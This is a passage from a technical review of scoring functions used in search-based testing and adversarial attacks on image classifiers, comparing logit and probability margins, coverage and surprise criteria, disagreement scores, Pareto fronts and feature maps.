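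This method is only as accurate as the small probabilities the service reports. If the service rounds to two decimals, the tester gets 0.98 and 0.02, and the logarithm of the ratio is 3.89 instead of 4. For the original logits (9, 2, 1), the rounded probabilities are 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00, so computing the ratio would mean dividing by zero. Replacing zeros with a small constant avoids the error, but then every competitor below 0.005 gets the same value. Rounding to three decimals is better and gives 0.999 and 0.001, for a margin of 6.91. But any competitor between 0.0005 and 0.0015 still appears as 0.001, so the true margin could be anywhere from about 6.5 to 7.6.

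Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested how much the choice of score affects attacks that follow the score's derivative. They compared seven scores on MNIST digits, using attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong label. When they picked that label at random, attacks using the logit margin succeeded every time. Attacks using the probability margin succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how they kept pixel values within the permitted range.

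They attribute this to saturation. Along a straight line from an image to its misclassified version, the target class's logit changed almost linearly, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve. The slope of that curve was tiny near the original image and much larger near the boundary, so no single weight could balance a probability-based score against the size of the change to the image. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends logits for the same reason.

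The logarithm appears to matter more here than the competitor. With one way of limiting the pixels, a score that rewarded raising the target's probability to 0.5 succeeded in 55% of cases, while a score based on the logarithm of that probability succeeded in all of them, although neither included a term for a competitor.

### When the two margins disagree about the better candidate

Most of this evidence does not carry over directly to a search that uses only ranks. The genetic algorithm of Maryam and colleagues keeps the 10 candidates with the lowest scores, regardless of how far apart the scores are. Both margins rank (8, 4, 1) ahead of (9, 2, 1), one by 3 and the other by 0.035. If the two margins put all candidates in the same order, and the search used the same random numbers, it would produce the same images with either one.

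With two labels, the logit margin m and the probability margin always rank candidates in the same order, because the probability margin is tanh(m/2), which rises with m. With three or more labels, the rankings can differ. Suppose one candidate has logits (2, 1, −5) and another has (2, 0.8, 0.8), with the correct label first. Their logit margins are 1.0 and 1.2, so the first candidate is closer to an error by that measure. Their probability margins are 0.462 and 0.436, so the second is closer by that one. The second candidate has two strong competitors that both take probability away from the correct label. This lowers the highest probabilities and narrows the gap between the top two. The logit margin depends only on the correct label and its strongest competitor.

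Neither order is right in general, because the score is meant to predict how much further an image has to change before its label flips, and that depends on how the logits respond to the next change. The logit margin is more consistent when logits are rescaled. If a network multiplied all its logits by 3, every image would keep its label, and all logit margins would triple and keep their order. The probability margins of the two candidates would become 0.905 and 0.922, which reverses their order. A rank-based search on probability margins can therefore behave differently on two networks that make identical decisions.

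The choice between probabilities and logits matters even more for algorithms that use the size of the score. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a genetic algorithm that sets each candidate's probability of becoming a parent by applying softmax to the fitness values. If such an algorithm used the negated probability margin as its fitness, without rescaling, the candidate with logits (8, 4, 1) would be only 1.04 times as likely to become a parent as the one with (9, 2, 1). With the negated logit margin, it would be 20 times as likely. The algorithm's temperature setting can stretch or compress these differences, but one setting cannot suit both the flat and the steep parts of the softmax curve.

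*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles attacks automatically, and it treats the choice between logits and probabilities as separate from the choice of loss formula. This separation is also useful for testers, because the term "margin-based fitness" alone doesn't specify whether the margin is computed from logits or probabilities.

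### Aiming for a chosen label

In a targeted search the tester wants one particular wrong label t. The corresponding score is

max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t,

or the same difference in probabilities. It is positive while some other label leads, and it turns negative when t has the highest score. The label to beat is usually the correct one at first, but a third label can take the lead on the way.

GenAttack uses a different targeted score, which it maximises:

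log p_t − log Σ_{j≠t} p_j.

GenAttack scores a candidate by the log of the target label's probability, p_t, minus the log of the other labels' total probability. Alzantot and colleagues chose this score over p_t alone because they found it more efficient to lower the other probabilities at the same time, and they used logarithms to avoid numerical problems. However, the probabilities add up to 1, so the other labels' total is 1 − p_t and the score equals log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), which ranks candidates exactly as p_t does. Any gain in efficiency must come from the spacing of the scores, which affects how GenAttack picks parents. A rise in p_t from 0.001 to 0.01 is a change of only 0.009, but it raises the score from −6.91 to −4.60. At a temperature of 1, this makes the better candidate about ten times as likely to become a parent. With p_t as the score, it would be only about 1% more likely.

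For this score, zero instead marks the point where the target has half the probability, which is more than it needs to be the predicted label. A target with probability 0.4 against two competitors with 0.3 each is already the predicted label, although the log ratio is −0.41. GenAttack therefore checks the predicted label directly.

Negative fitness values can also break formulas that expect positive ones. To combine two parents, GenAttack's published rule takes each pixel from the first parent with a probability equal to that parent's fitness divided by the sum of both parents' fitness values. If the first parent's fitness is −6 and the second's is −2, this probability is 0.75, so the worse parent contributes most of the pixels.

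A search aimed at one wrong label needs a larger change to the image if that label is a bad choice. In Carlini and Wagner's attacks on digit images, which used logit margins, the easiest wrong label required an average change of 1.94 (the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1). A random wrong label required 3.47, and the hardest 6.03. They describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original. With 1,000 labels, attacking every wrong label would take 999 searches per seed.

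### Cut-offs and rescaling

Carlini and Wagner's final loss, which many later attacks adopted, adds a cut-off to the targeted logit margin:

max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ ).

The constant κ (kappa) is zero or positive. The attack minimises the sum of this loss, multiplied by a weight, and the distance between the changed image and the original. The loss stops falling once the target leads by κ, so after that the attack can reduce the sum only by shrinking the change. Without this cut-off, the attack could keep reducing the sum by increasing the target's lead, even if that required a larger change to the image.

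If κ is zero, the result sits right at the boundary, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns that a slight further change may restore the original label. A larger κ adds a safety margin. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) applies this to a classifier that separates harmless network traffic from attacks. Packet timing shifts slightly in transit, so a disguised attack that barely passes as harmless when sent might be classified as an attack when it arrives. The study therefore requires a lead of 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%, that the traffic is harmless. This conversion works because there are only two labels. With more labels, a lead of 0.2 guarantees only that the target's probability is 1.22 times that of the runner-up.

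In a search that only ranks candidates, the cut-off ranks all candidates beyond −κ equally. This is useful if the search has a second criterion, such as the size of the change, for choosing among them.

Rescaling addresses networks with extreme logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss,

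DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the logit margin. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. For (9, 2, 1) the ratio without the minus sign is 7/8, and for (90, 20, 10) it is 70/80.

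The table below gives the scores of the four outputs used so far. Croce and Hein maximise DLR, so the table reverses its sign to make lower better in every column.

| Logits, correct label first | Probability of correct label | Probability margin | Logit margin | DLR, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 2, 1) | 0.999 | 0.998 | 7.0 | 0.875 |
| (8, 4, 1) | 0.981 | 0.963 | 4.0 | 0.571 |
| (2, 1, −5) | 0.731 | 0.462 | 1.0 | 0.143 |
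| (2, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.624 | 0.436 | 1.2 | 1.000 |

The last row is the best candidate by either probability score and the worst by DLR. This is partly intended, because Croce and Hein want the loss to favour images with a single strong competitor. But whenever the two strongest competitors tie, the numerator and denominator are equal and the ratio is 1, even for logits such as (2, 1.9, 1.9) that are very close to an error. The ratio would also be 1 in a targeted attack if the target had the third-largest logit, so the targeted version replaces z_(3) in the denominator with the average of z_(3) and z_(4).

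In gradient-based attacks, the rescaling helped in some cases and rarely did much harm. Croce and Hein compared DLR with the plain logit margin on 43 networks trained to resist small pixel changes. The plain margin did up to 21% worse on individual networks and never more than 5% better. They did not test either score in a genetic algorithm. Multiplying all the logits by one constant would not change the order of the logit margins there, which removes much of the reason for rescaling, but the blind spot would remain.

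### After the label has changed

The test by Maryam and colleagues stops at the first negative margin, so how their score ranks misclassified images does not matter. Other tests keep searching after that point, and their scores lead them to different kinds of failure.

Bartlett and colleagues designed Pixel-SOO, a differential evolution search that changes individual pixels. While the classifier still predicts the original label, the score is the ordinary margin, which is the highest probability minus the second highest. Once the predicted label changes, the score is the negative of the highest probability, so it drops sharply at the boundary. If the top two probabilities are 0.41 and 0.40 and the two labels swap places, the score falls from 0.01 to −0.41, whereas the ordinary margin falls only to −0.01.

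The jump does not affect a search that uses ranks, because both scores rank every misclassified image above every correctly classified one. The scores differ in how they order the misclassified images. Suppose the classifier assigns 0.60 to the wrong label and 0.39 to the correct label for one image, and 0.50 and 0.02 for another. Pixel-SOO ranks the first image higher because its wrong label has more probability. The ordinary margin ranks the second higher (−0.48 against −0.21) because its correct label trails by more. Bartlett and colleagues let the search run for five more rounds after a flip, which gives the second part of the score some time to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

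DeepJanus instead aims to stay at the boundary. It multiplies the margins of the two digits in a pair and minimises the product. Two correctly classified digits with margins of 0.6 and 0.2 score 0.12. Two misclassified digits with margins of −0.4 and −0.3 also score 0.12, so the score does not reward pushing both across the boundary. When only one digit is classified correctly, the product is negative, and Riccio and Tonella replace it with −1. All such pairs therefore tie on this score, and a separate score favours pairs whose digits look alike.

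Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, reward confusion instead. They search the latent space of a GAN with two alternative scores, both of which they maximise. The top-label score is 1 − p_(1), where p_(1) is the highest probability of any label. It does not involve the correct label at all. The two-label score is

1 − (p_(1) − p_(2)) + 1 − p_y,

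which rewards a small gap between the top two labels and a low probability for the correct one.

The next table applies the scores to four outputs.

| Probabilities | Margin (lower is better) | Pixel-SOO (lower is better) | Top-label score (higher is better) | Two-label score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 0.41, wrong 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 1.58 |
| Correct 0.40, wrong 0.41 | −0.01 | −0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
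| Correct 0.04, wrong 0.95 | −0.91 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Correct 0.02, two wrong labels at 0.49 | −0.47 | −0.49 | 0.51 | 1.98 |

The first row is a correct answer and the other three are errors. The top-label score does not distinguish the first two rows, and the two-label score barely does. Both scores rank the confident error in the third row last, below the correct answer. If the correct label is the runner-up after a flip, the two-label score reduces to 2 − p_(1), so maximizing it moves the search back towards the tie. The score reaches its maximum of 2 only when wrong labels tie for first place and the correct label has zero probability.

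The two-label score did better in the experiments. On digits, 35% of all the images the search generated were misclassified, compared with 24% for the top-label score. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 75% and 58%. The two-label score also produced more confident errors. Among the misclassified aeroplanes, 29% had a wrong label with a probability above 0.9, compared with 9% for the top-label score, which penalises a high probability for any label. These percentages count every image from every round, including slight variations on earlier ones, so they cannot be compared with the share of seeds for which other tests find a failure.

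Nesmachnow and Toutouh also count a correctly classified image as a successful attack if its top two probabilities are close enough. On CIFAR-10, the top-label score produced 247,634 correctly classified images with a gap of less than 0.1, while the two-label score produced 38,153. These images show where the classifier is unsure, but they are not errors, and rewarding ties risks drawing the search towards images that people find ambiguous. Nesmachnow and Toutouh compare their two scores with each other, not with the ordinary margin, so their results give no reason to replace the margin when the goal is to find errors.

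### Plateaus, overconfident networks and changing competitors

A margin can guide the search only if it differs between candidates, and on an overconfident network the probability margin may not. Multiply the logits of the first example by 10, and the two outputs become (90, 20, 10) and (80, 40, 10). The strongest competitor's probability is about 4 × 10⁻³¹ in the first and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the second. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 1 minus either number to 1, so both probability margins are exactly 1. The second image is much closer to an error, but a search that uses probability margins is on a plateau and has to choose between the two at random. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, the probability margin rounds to 1 once the logit margin reaches about 18.

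Croce and Hein demonstrate the corresponding problem for gradient-based attacks. On a published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the derivative was zero, and a standard attack was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which does not change any label, gave a much more accurate picture of the network's weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a similar case, in which a defence looked stronger than it was until the attack rescaled the logits. It also notes the drawback that the attacker has to try many values to find a suitable factor.

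For a black-box search, taking the logarithm of the probabilities is the easier remedy. A computer can store the value 4 × 10⁻³¹, and taking logarithms recovers the logit margin of 70. The method fails if the service rounds its output.

Some plateaus have other causes, such as steps that are too small to change the image noticeably. Whatever the cause, the algorithm of Maryam and colleagues doubles the size of its random changes each time the best score is exactly the same as in the previous round, and returns to the original size as soon as the score changes. After five such rounds in a row, the changes are 32 times as large as at the start. Larger changes can move the search off a plateau, but they are also more likely to alter what the image shows.

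The nearest competitor can also change during the search. The margin does not jump when this happens, but the direction that reduces it may change abruptly. Suppose one variant of a 9 has the logits 3 for 9, 2.5 for 4 and 0 for 7, while another has 3, 0 and 2.5. Both have a margin of 0.5, and a genetic algorithm may combine them. If the logits changed linearly with the input, the average of the two images would have the logits 3, 1.25 and 1.25, and a margin of 1.75. The child would be worse than either parent because the parents were close to different wrong labels. Real networks are not linear, so this will not always happen, but it is one argument for fixing the target label. A compromise is to follow one competitor until another is clearly closer, as Mimicry can when it moves towards a rival class.

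### Services that return only some scores or none

A commercial service may not return all the probabilities. This is often harmless for an untargeted search, because the margin needs only the two highest values while the classifier is right, and the test has already succeeded once the top label is wrong. A targeted search is harder because the target usually starts far down the list, so its score is not returned. Bhambri and colleagues describe an attack by Ilyas and colleagues that starts from an image of the target class and moves it step by step towards the original, while keeping the target among the k labels that the service reports.

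If the service reports labels without scores, the tester cannot compute any margin. When it returns several ranked labels, Ilyas and colleagues substitute a coarse score based on the ranking. When it returns only the top label, every correctly classified candidate gets the same score, and the search faces the flag problem again.

One way out is to measure distance in the input instead of in the output. Opt-Attack, which Cheng and colleagues developed for this setting, scores a direction rather than an image. For a direction θ, starting from the original image x₀, the score is the smallest distance λ at which the classifier changes its label:

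g(θ) = min λ > 0 such that label(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y.

The attack first takes coarse steps along the direction until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the change. This turns a series of yes-or-no answers into a distance that varies with the direction, so an algorithm can again rank candidates. Each distance requires several queries. Locating the boundary to within a thousandth of the initial interval takes ten halvings, while a service that returns probabilities provides a margin with every query.

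## Scoring by coverage, surprise, disagreement and diversity

The margin depends only on a network's output for a single candidate. A search that minimises it may therefore keep finding the same weakness, because a second 9 with a gap at the top scores as well as the first. Calculating the margin also requires a correct label, which a newly generated image may lack. Researchers have proposed other scores to address these problems. Some reward images that activate parts of the network earlier tests did not, some reward images on which two networks disagree, and some reward distance from failures already found.

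### Neuron coverage

For every input, each neuron in a network outputs a number called its activation. Neuron coverage is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. DeepXplore, a tool from 2017, introduced the idea and raises coverage by following derivatives. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, use this definition for a set of tests T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t:

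NC = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n for input x, rescaled within its layer to lie between 0 and 1.

In a network with six neurons and an activation threshold of 0.5, one image produces the activations (0.9, 0, 0.3, 0, 0.6, 0) and another produces (0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0.7, 0). Together they activate the first, second and fifth neurons, so coverage is 3/6, or 50%. A candidate that raises the fourth neuron's activation to 0.6 increases coverage to 67%, and the search keeps it even if the classifier labels it correctly with a margin of 0.99. A misclassified candidate that activates only the fifth neuron does not increase coverage.

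A candidate's value thus depends on which tests came before it. It also depends heavily on the threshold. Across eight networks, Harel-Canada and colleagues measured average coverage of 85.6% for unaltered test images at a threshold of 0, and 1.2% at 0.75.

Later variants use more than one threshold. k-multisection neuron coverage divides the range of a neuron's activations on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If the range is 0 to 8 and k is 4, activations of 1 and 7 cover two of the four sections. Neuron boundary coverage counts activations outside the range, such as 9. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists more than 40 such criteria for feedforward networks alone.

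### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy measures how far a candidate's activations lie from those of the training data. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) describes three versions. In all of them, α(x) is the vector of activations that input x produces in a chosen layer.

The likelihood version scores an input as −log f(x), where f is a density estimated by placing a small bell curve on the vector of every training image and averaging the curves. An input where the density is 0.1 scores 2.3, and one where it is 0.001 scores 6.9.

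The distance version is a ratio:

‖α(x) − α(x_a)‖ / ‖α(x_a) − α(x_b)‖.

Here x_a is the nearest training image with the same predicted label as x, and x_b is the training image nearest to x_a among those with a different predicted label. Suppose a candidate has the activations (−3, 0), x_a has (0, 0) and x_b has (3, 4). The distance from the candidate to x_a is 3 and the distance from x_a to x_b is 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. A candidate at (−6, 0) with the same x_a and x_b would score 1.2.

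The Mahalanobis version measures distance from the average vector μ of the predicted class and allows for how much the activations normally vary:

(α(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (α(x) − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training vectors. If two uncorrelated activations have variances of 4 and 1, a departure of 2 from the average adds 1 to the score in the first and 4 in the second.

Surprise coverage turns these scores into a percentage. It divides the range from 0 to an upper limit into equal buckets and measures the percentage of buckets that contain at least one test. With a limit of 2 and four buckets, scores of 0.6 and 1.2 fall in two different buckets, so coverage is 50%. A search can also use the raw score. Vekariya and colleagues keep a changed image if it is more surprising than the image it came from.

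These formulas don't need the correct label, but they do need training data and activations, which many black-box testers don't have. A high surprise score doesn't prove that the classifier made an error, or even that the input is valid, because an image of static can also lie far from the training data.

### Disagreement between models

If two classifiers give different labels to a valid image that belongs to only one class, at least one of them is wrong. A tester can know this without knowing the correct label. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, search for such images using the Euclidean distance between the two probability vectors, p and q, and add one when the predicted labels differ:

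D(x) = ‖p(x) − q(x)‖ + 1 if the labels differ, and ‖p(x) − q(x)‖ if they agree.

The search maximises D. Suppose two models give one image the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). They agree on the label, and the distance is 0.49. For another image, they give (0.48, 0.42, 0.10) and (0.42, 0.48, 0.10). They disagree on the label, but the distance is only 0.08. Distance alone would rank the first image higher, but D adds 1 when the labels differ, so the first image scores 0.49 and the second 1.08. Images on which the models disagree always score higher than images on which they agree, because the probability vectors of two models that agree on the label are less than 1 apart.

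A disagreement score cannot detect errors that both models share, and two models with similar training data may share many. It is best suited to choosing between models of similar accuracy or checking a compressed model against the original. Images made to fool one network are a poor way to find disagreements. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment by Tian and colleagues in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial digits made the compared models disagree.

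DeepMetis, a tool from the group that built DeepJanus, compares a classifier with versions of it that have deliberate faults. In mutation testing, the tester injects a fault into training, for example by corrupting some training labels. The resulting network is called a mutant, and a test "kills" it by distinguishing it from the original. Because training involves chance, one mutant's mistake may have nothing to do with the injected fault, so DeepMetis evaluates each candidate on several trained copies.

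A simplified score of this kind is the share of mutant copies that mislabel an image minus the share of original copies that do. If two of five mutant copies and none of the five original copies mislabel a 9, the score is 0.4. If four mutant copies and no original mislabel it, the score is 0.8, and if all ten copies do, the score is 0. Because the score changes in steps of 0.2, a search also needs a finer signal, such as the average margin over the copies. The resulting images make a test set more sensitive to faults that may appear in later versions of the classifier, which is a different goal from finding errors in the present one. The method takes a lot of computation because it requires training all the copies and running every candidate image through each of them.

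### Distance to the seed and to earlier failures

Distance to the seed is usually a second score beside the margin, used to keep the seed's label credible. The choice of distance matters because different distances can rank the same inputs differently. For example, with pixel values from 0 to 1, one input might change a single pixel by 0.6 and another might change nine pixels by 0.2 each. The first is closer to the seed by number of changed pixels (1 versus 9), the second is closer by largest change to any pixel (0.2 versus 0.6), and both have a Euclidean distance of 0.6.

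Vekariya and colleagues object to strict limits on such distances. Fog, dim light and motion blur change most of an image's pixels but leave the object recognisable. A large distance is therefore only weak evidence that the label has changed, although a small one suggests that it has been preserved.

Scoring candidates by their distance from earlier failures rewards novelty. DiffGAN uses the cosine distance between the pixel values of two images, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A candidate's score is its smallest distance to any failure found so far. If the search has found two four-pixel failures, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), the candidate (1, 0.9, 0, 0) scores only 0.001 because it is so close to the first. The candidate (1, 0, 1, 0) is equally far from both and scores 0.5. To save time, DiffGAN groups similar failures into clusters and compares the candidate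 with one representative of each.

This measure ignores uniform changes in brightness. Halving the brightness of an image doesn't change the angle of its vector, so (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has a distance of zero from (1, 1, 0, 0), and a failure caused by dim light would count as a repeat.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

Coverage is worth maximising in a search for errors only if tests with higher coverage find more errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether they do by modifying two gradient-based attacks to also reward images whose activations were spread evenly across a layer, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the weight of this reward and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for six classifiers and two networks that steer a car. They correlated coverage with the attacks' success rate for each combination of the eight networks, the two attacks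 and four thresholds.

Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only 2 were strongly positive (0.7 or more), both from the same network and the same attack. Images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose, as 44 of 64 correlations showed. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushed predictions towards those classes, which worked against finding diverse failures.

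Some of the negative correlation may reflect a trade-off, because the attack had to divide its effort between two goals. Its average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 53% at a weight of 1 and 35% at a weight of 100,000. The experiment therefore does not show that high coverage itself makes a test worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, but they do not call it useless.

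Later studies with different designs mostly agree with the earlier ones. Guo and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Li and colleagues that found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and misclassification of natural images. Li and colleagues attributed the apparent success of high-coverage tests to the adversarial way the tests were made. In 2024, Yan and colleagues compared test suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial images. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, but neuron-based coverage did not. This result supports using surprise to detect adversarial images, but it does not show whether a search guided by surprise finds more errors. A 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues found correlations for some criteria, but they were not consistent across test-set sizes and datasets.

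Newer criteria are designed to work without thresholds. Neural coverage (NLC), proposed in 2023, is based on how much the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that NLC can fall when tests are added. Suppose a neuron has activations of 10 and −10 on two tests, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

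NLC's inventors avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but the final value then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 5 and −5 come first, it is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found differences of up to 10.42% between the highest and lowest values. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that a search could still try to maximise it, but because order matters, the same candidate can be kept in one run and discarded in another.

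#### The case for coverage

Kim and colleagues reject one criterion but defend the idea of coverage against the common practice of judging it by the faults it reveals. They mainly argue that coverage and the power to reveal faults are different properties. A set of rare, difficult images may produce many errors and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested, just as one test that crashes a program covers less code than a full set of tests that all pass. A good test set therefore needs both difficult and ordinary images.

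They also argue that an image can be useful even if it doesn't currently cause an error. They altered CIFAR-10 test images with an attack but kept every predicted label unchanged, then ran the original and altered sets on 101 mutants. The altered set killed 46 and the original 44. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result counts against the assumption that they are worthless. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage criteria on varied faults, preferably real ones, or on whether they lead a test generator to inputs that reveal faults. Guo and colleagues likewise want to redefine coverage around goals such as robustness and fairness rather than abandon it.

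This is a reasonable defence of coverage as a measure of how broad a test set is, but a weak argument for using it as a fitness function to find errors. If coverage and fault-finding are different properties, there is no particular reason to expect a search that maximises coverage to find faults.

In the largest recent comparison, Vekariya and colleagues combined seven coverage and surprise criteria with three ways of choosing the next image to alter, and ran all 21 combinations on four image datasets for up to 15,000 rounds. The alterations included fog, rain, blur and changes of brightness. All the criteria ended with similar coverage values, so the comparison does not settle which criterion is best. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, searches guided by neuron coverage reached 63.1% neuron coverage, while searches guided by a much simpler score, the distance of an image's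 activations from its class average, reached 66.2%.

Searches took an average of 128 minutes with the simple distance, almost nine times as long with neuron coverage, and more than two days with k-multisection coverage.

The rule for choosing which image to alter next made more difference than the criterion. TensorFuzz, which favours recently altered images, produced failures from only 7% of the seeds. DeepHunter, which lowers the chance of picking an image each time it is used, reached 65%. A new rule that caps the alterations per seed reached 78%. When Vekariya and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-100 classifier on the failures, those from the new rule improved accuracy on unseen failures by 60 percentage points more than those from TensorFuzz.

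Every one of these searches used some form of coverage or surprise, so the study cannot show whether either helped. The seven criteria could have produced similar results because they all helped equally, or because the alterations alone produced the results. A run that kept altered images at random would distinguish between these explanations. Guo and colleagues found eight papers that examine the effect of coverage guidance, but still consider the question insufficiently explored.

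### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Most of these scores are more useful when combined with another. The simplest way to combine two scores is to multiply one by a weight and add the other. The table shows four invented candidates scored on the margin and the number of changed pixels, both of which should be low. The last three columns give margin + w × pixels for three values of the weight w.

| Candidate | Margin | Changed pixels | w = 0.01 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.2 |
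|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.15 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| D | −0.05 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 1.55 |

Candidate D ranks first at the lowest weight, B at the middle weight and A at the highest. The tester has to choose the weight before knowing what trade-offs are possible. At w = 0.2, the search ranks a correctly classified image with one changed pixel above the only failure in the table.

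Using a Pareto front avoids this choice. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The front consists of all candidates that no other candidate dominates. B dominates C because it has a lower margin and fewer changed pixels. No candidate dominates A, B or D, so they form the front and the search keeps all three. C goes into a second front, which the search uses only if it has room for more candidates.

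A front can also keep candidates that no weight would select. If B had a margin of 0.35, it would still be on the front, since A has a higher margin and D has more changed pixels. But for every positive weight, either A or D would have a lower sum than B. A search using a weighted sum would drop B, even if a small change to B would have led to a failure with four changed pixels.

A Pareto front may fill up with candidates that score very well on the easy objective but poorly on the one that matters. For example, the unaltered seed has zero changed pixels, so no other candidate can dominate it, although it is useless as a test result. Algorithms such as NSGA-II, which sorts candidates into successive fronts, therefore also favour candidates in thinly populated parts of a front. Bartlett and colleagues built Pixel-MOO, a Pareto-based counterpart to their single-score pixel search.

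DiffGAN uses NSGA-II with two scores, disagreement and distance to earlier failures. Each candidate is a vector of 100 numbers in the latent space of a GAN, which turns it into an image. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DiffGAN on eight pairs of classifiers. It found four times as many images on which the classifiers disagreed as DRFuzz, an earlier tool, did in the same time. Its images were also more varied, and more of them were valid. DRFuzz alters existing seeds instead of searching a latent space, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the GAN.

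### Searching a map of features

The distance between pixel values is a poor guide to why two failures differ. DeepHyperion, which Zohdinasab and colleagues introduced in 2021, describes images by features that people can name, such as the slant and boldness of a digit. A program can measure boldness by counting bright pixels and slant by fitting a straight line through them. DeepHyperion divides each feature's range into intervals to form a map of cells, and keeps the candidate with the lowest margin in each cell.

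The table shows a small invented map of 9s, with the margin of the best candidate in each cell.

| | Leans left | Upright | Leans right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | −0.31 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| Medium | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Bold | 0.05 | 0.58 | empty |

Suppose the search now creates a thin, upright 9 with a margin of 0.10 and a bold, right-leaning 9 with a margin of 0.90. The thin 9 replaces the one with a margin of 0.22, and the bold 9 fills the empty cell. A search on the margin alone would probably discard both, since other candidates are much closer to being misclassified or already are. The map keeps them because each candidate competes only with others that look similar. The search can then alter any image on the map, so the bold 9 may lead to a failure that the search would not have reached from the thin ones.

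This changes how many failures a search returns and how many of them are distinct. A margin search might return 200 misclassified 9s that are all thin and lean left. On the map above, they would occupy one cell and count as one distinct failure. The map has only two misclassified images, but they count as two distinct failures. Counting distinct failures separately matters because raw totals can be very large. Vekariya and colleagues report about 1.5 million misclassified images from about 54,000 seeds.

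The number of distinct failures depends on how finely the tester divides the map. A grid of nine cells can count at most nine distinct failures, and a grid of 100 cells would split some of those cells further, so two tools are comparable only on the same grid. Such a count can be coarse. Kim and colleagues applied another method by Zohdinasab and colleagues, which groups images by similarity instead of by named features, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It produced 40 groups, so by this measure 40 well-chosen images are as diverse as the whole set. Failures in different cells can also share a cause. The two failures in the example may both occur because the classifier has trouble with thin strokes.

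DeepAtash, a later related tool, concentrates on one cell that the tester selects. For example, the tester might select the cell for thin, right-leaning digits if users of a form-reading system mostly write that way. The search scores candidates by both their margin and their distance from the selected cell. The aim is to collect many failures with the chosen features, for instance to retrain the classifier. DeepHyperion is the better choice for finding where a classifier fails. Once the tester knows that, DeepAtash is better for gathering examples.

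## Running the search

A search algorithm selects which candidates to keep based on their scores and determines how to make new ones. In their survey of coverage-guided testing, Guo and colleagues sort these algorithms into four families: population-based search, tree-based search, greedy search, and walks that change direction based on feedback from earlier steps. Maryam and colleagues' genetic algorithm is population-based. It is short enough to follow line by line, and many other algorithms share parts of it.

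### A genetic algorithm, round by round

In every round, until a margin turns negative or 250 rounds have passed, the algorithm keeps the 10 best of its 25 latent vectors and replaces the other 15. The first 25 vectors and all later children go through mutation, which adds noise to every entry:

z′ = z + δε.

Each entry of ε is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, and δ is the step size.

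The algorithm starts each child with crossover, picking two survivors at random, cutting both vectors at the same random position, and joining the first part of one to the second part of the other. It then mutates the result and clamps any entry outside the range observed for that generator to the nearest end of the range.

Keeping fewer survivors concentrates the search on the current best candidates. This may find a failure sooner, but the search can also get stuck in a local optimum. Keeping more survivors makes the search explore more widely.

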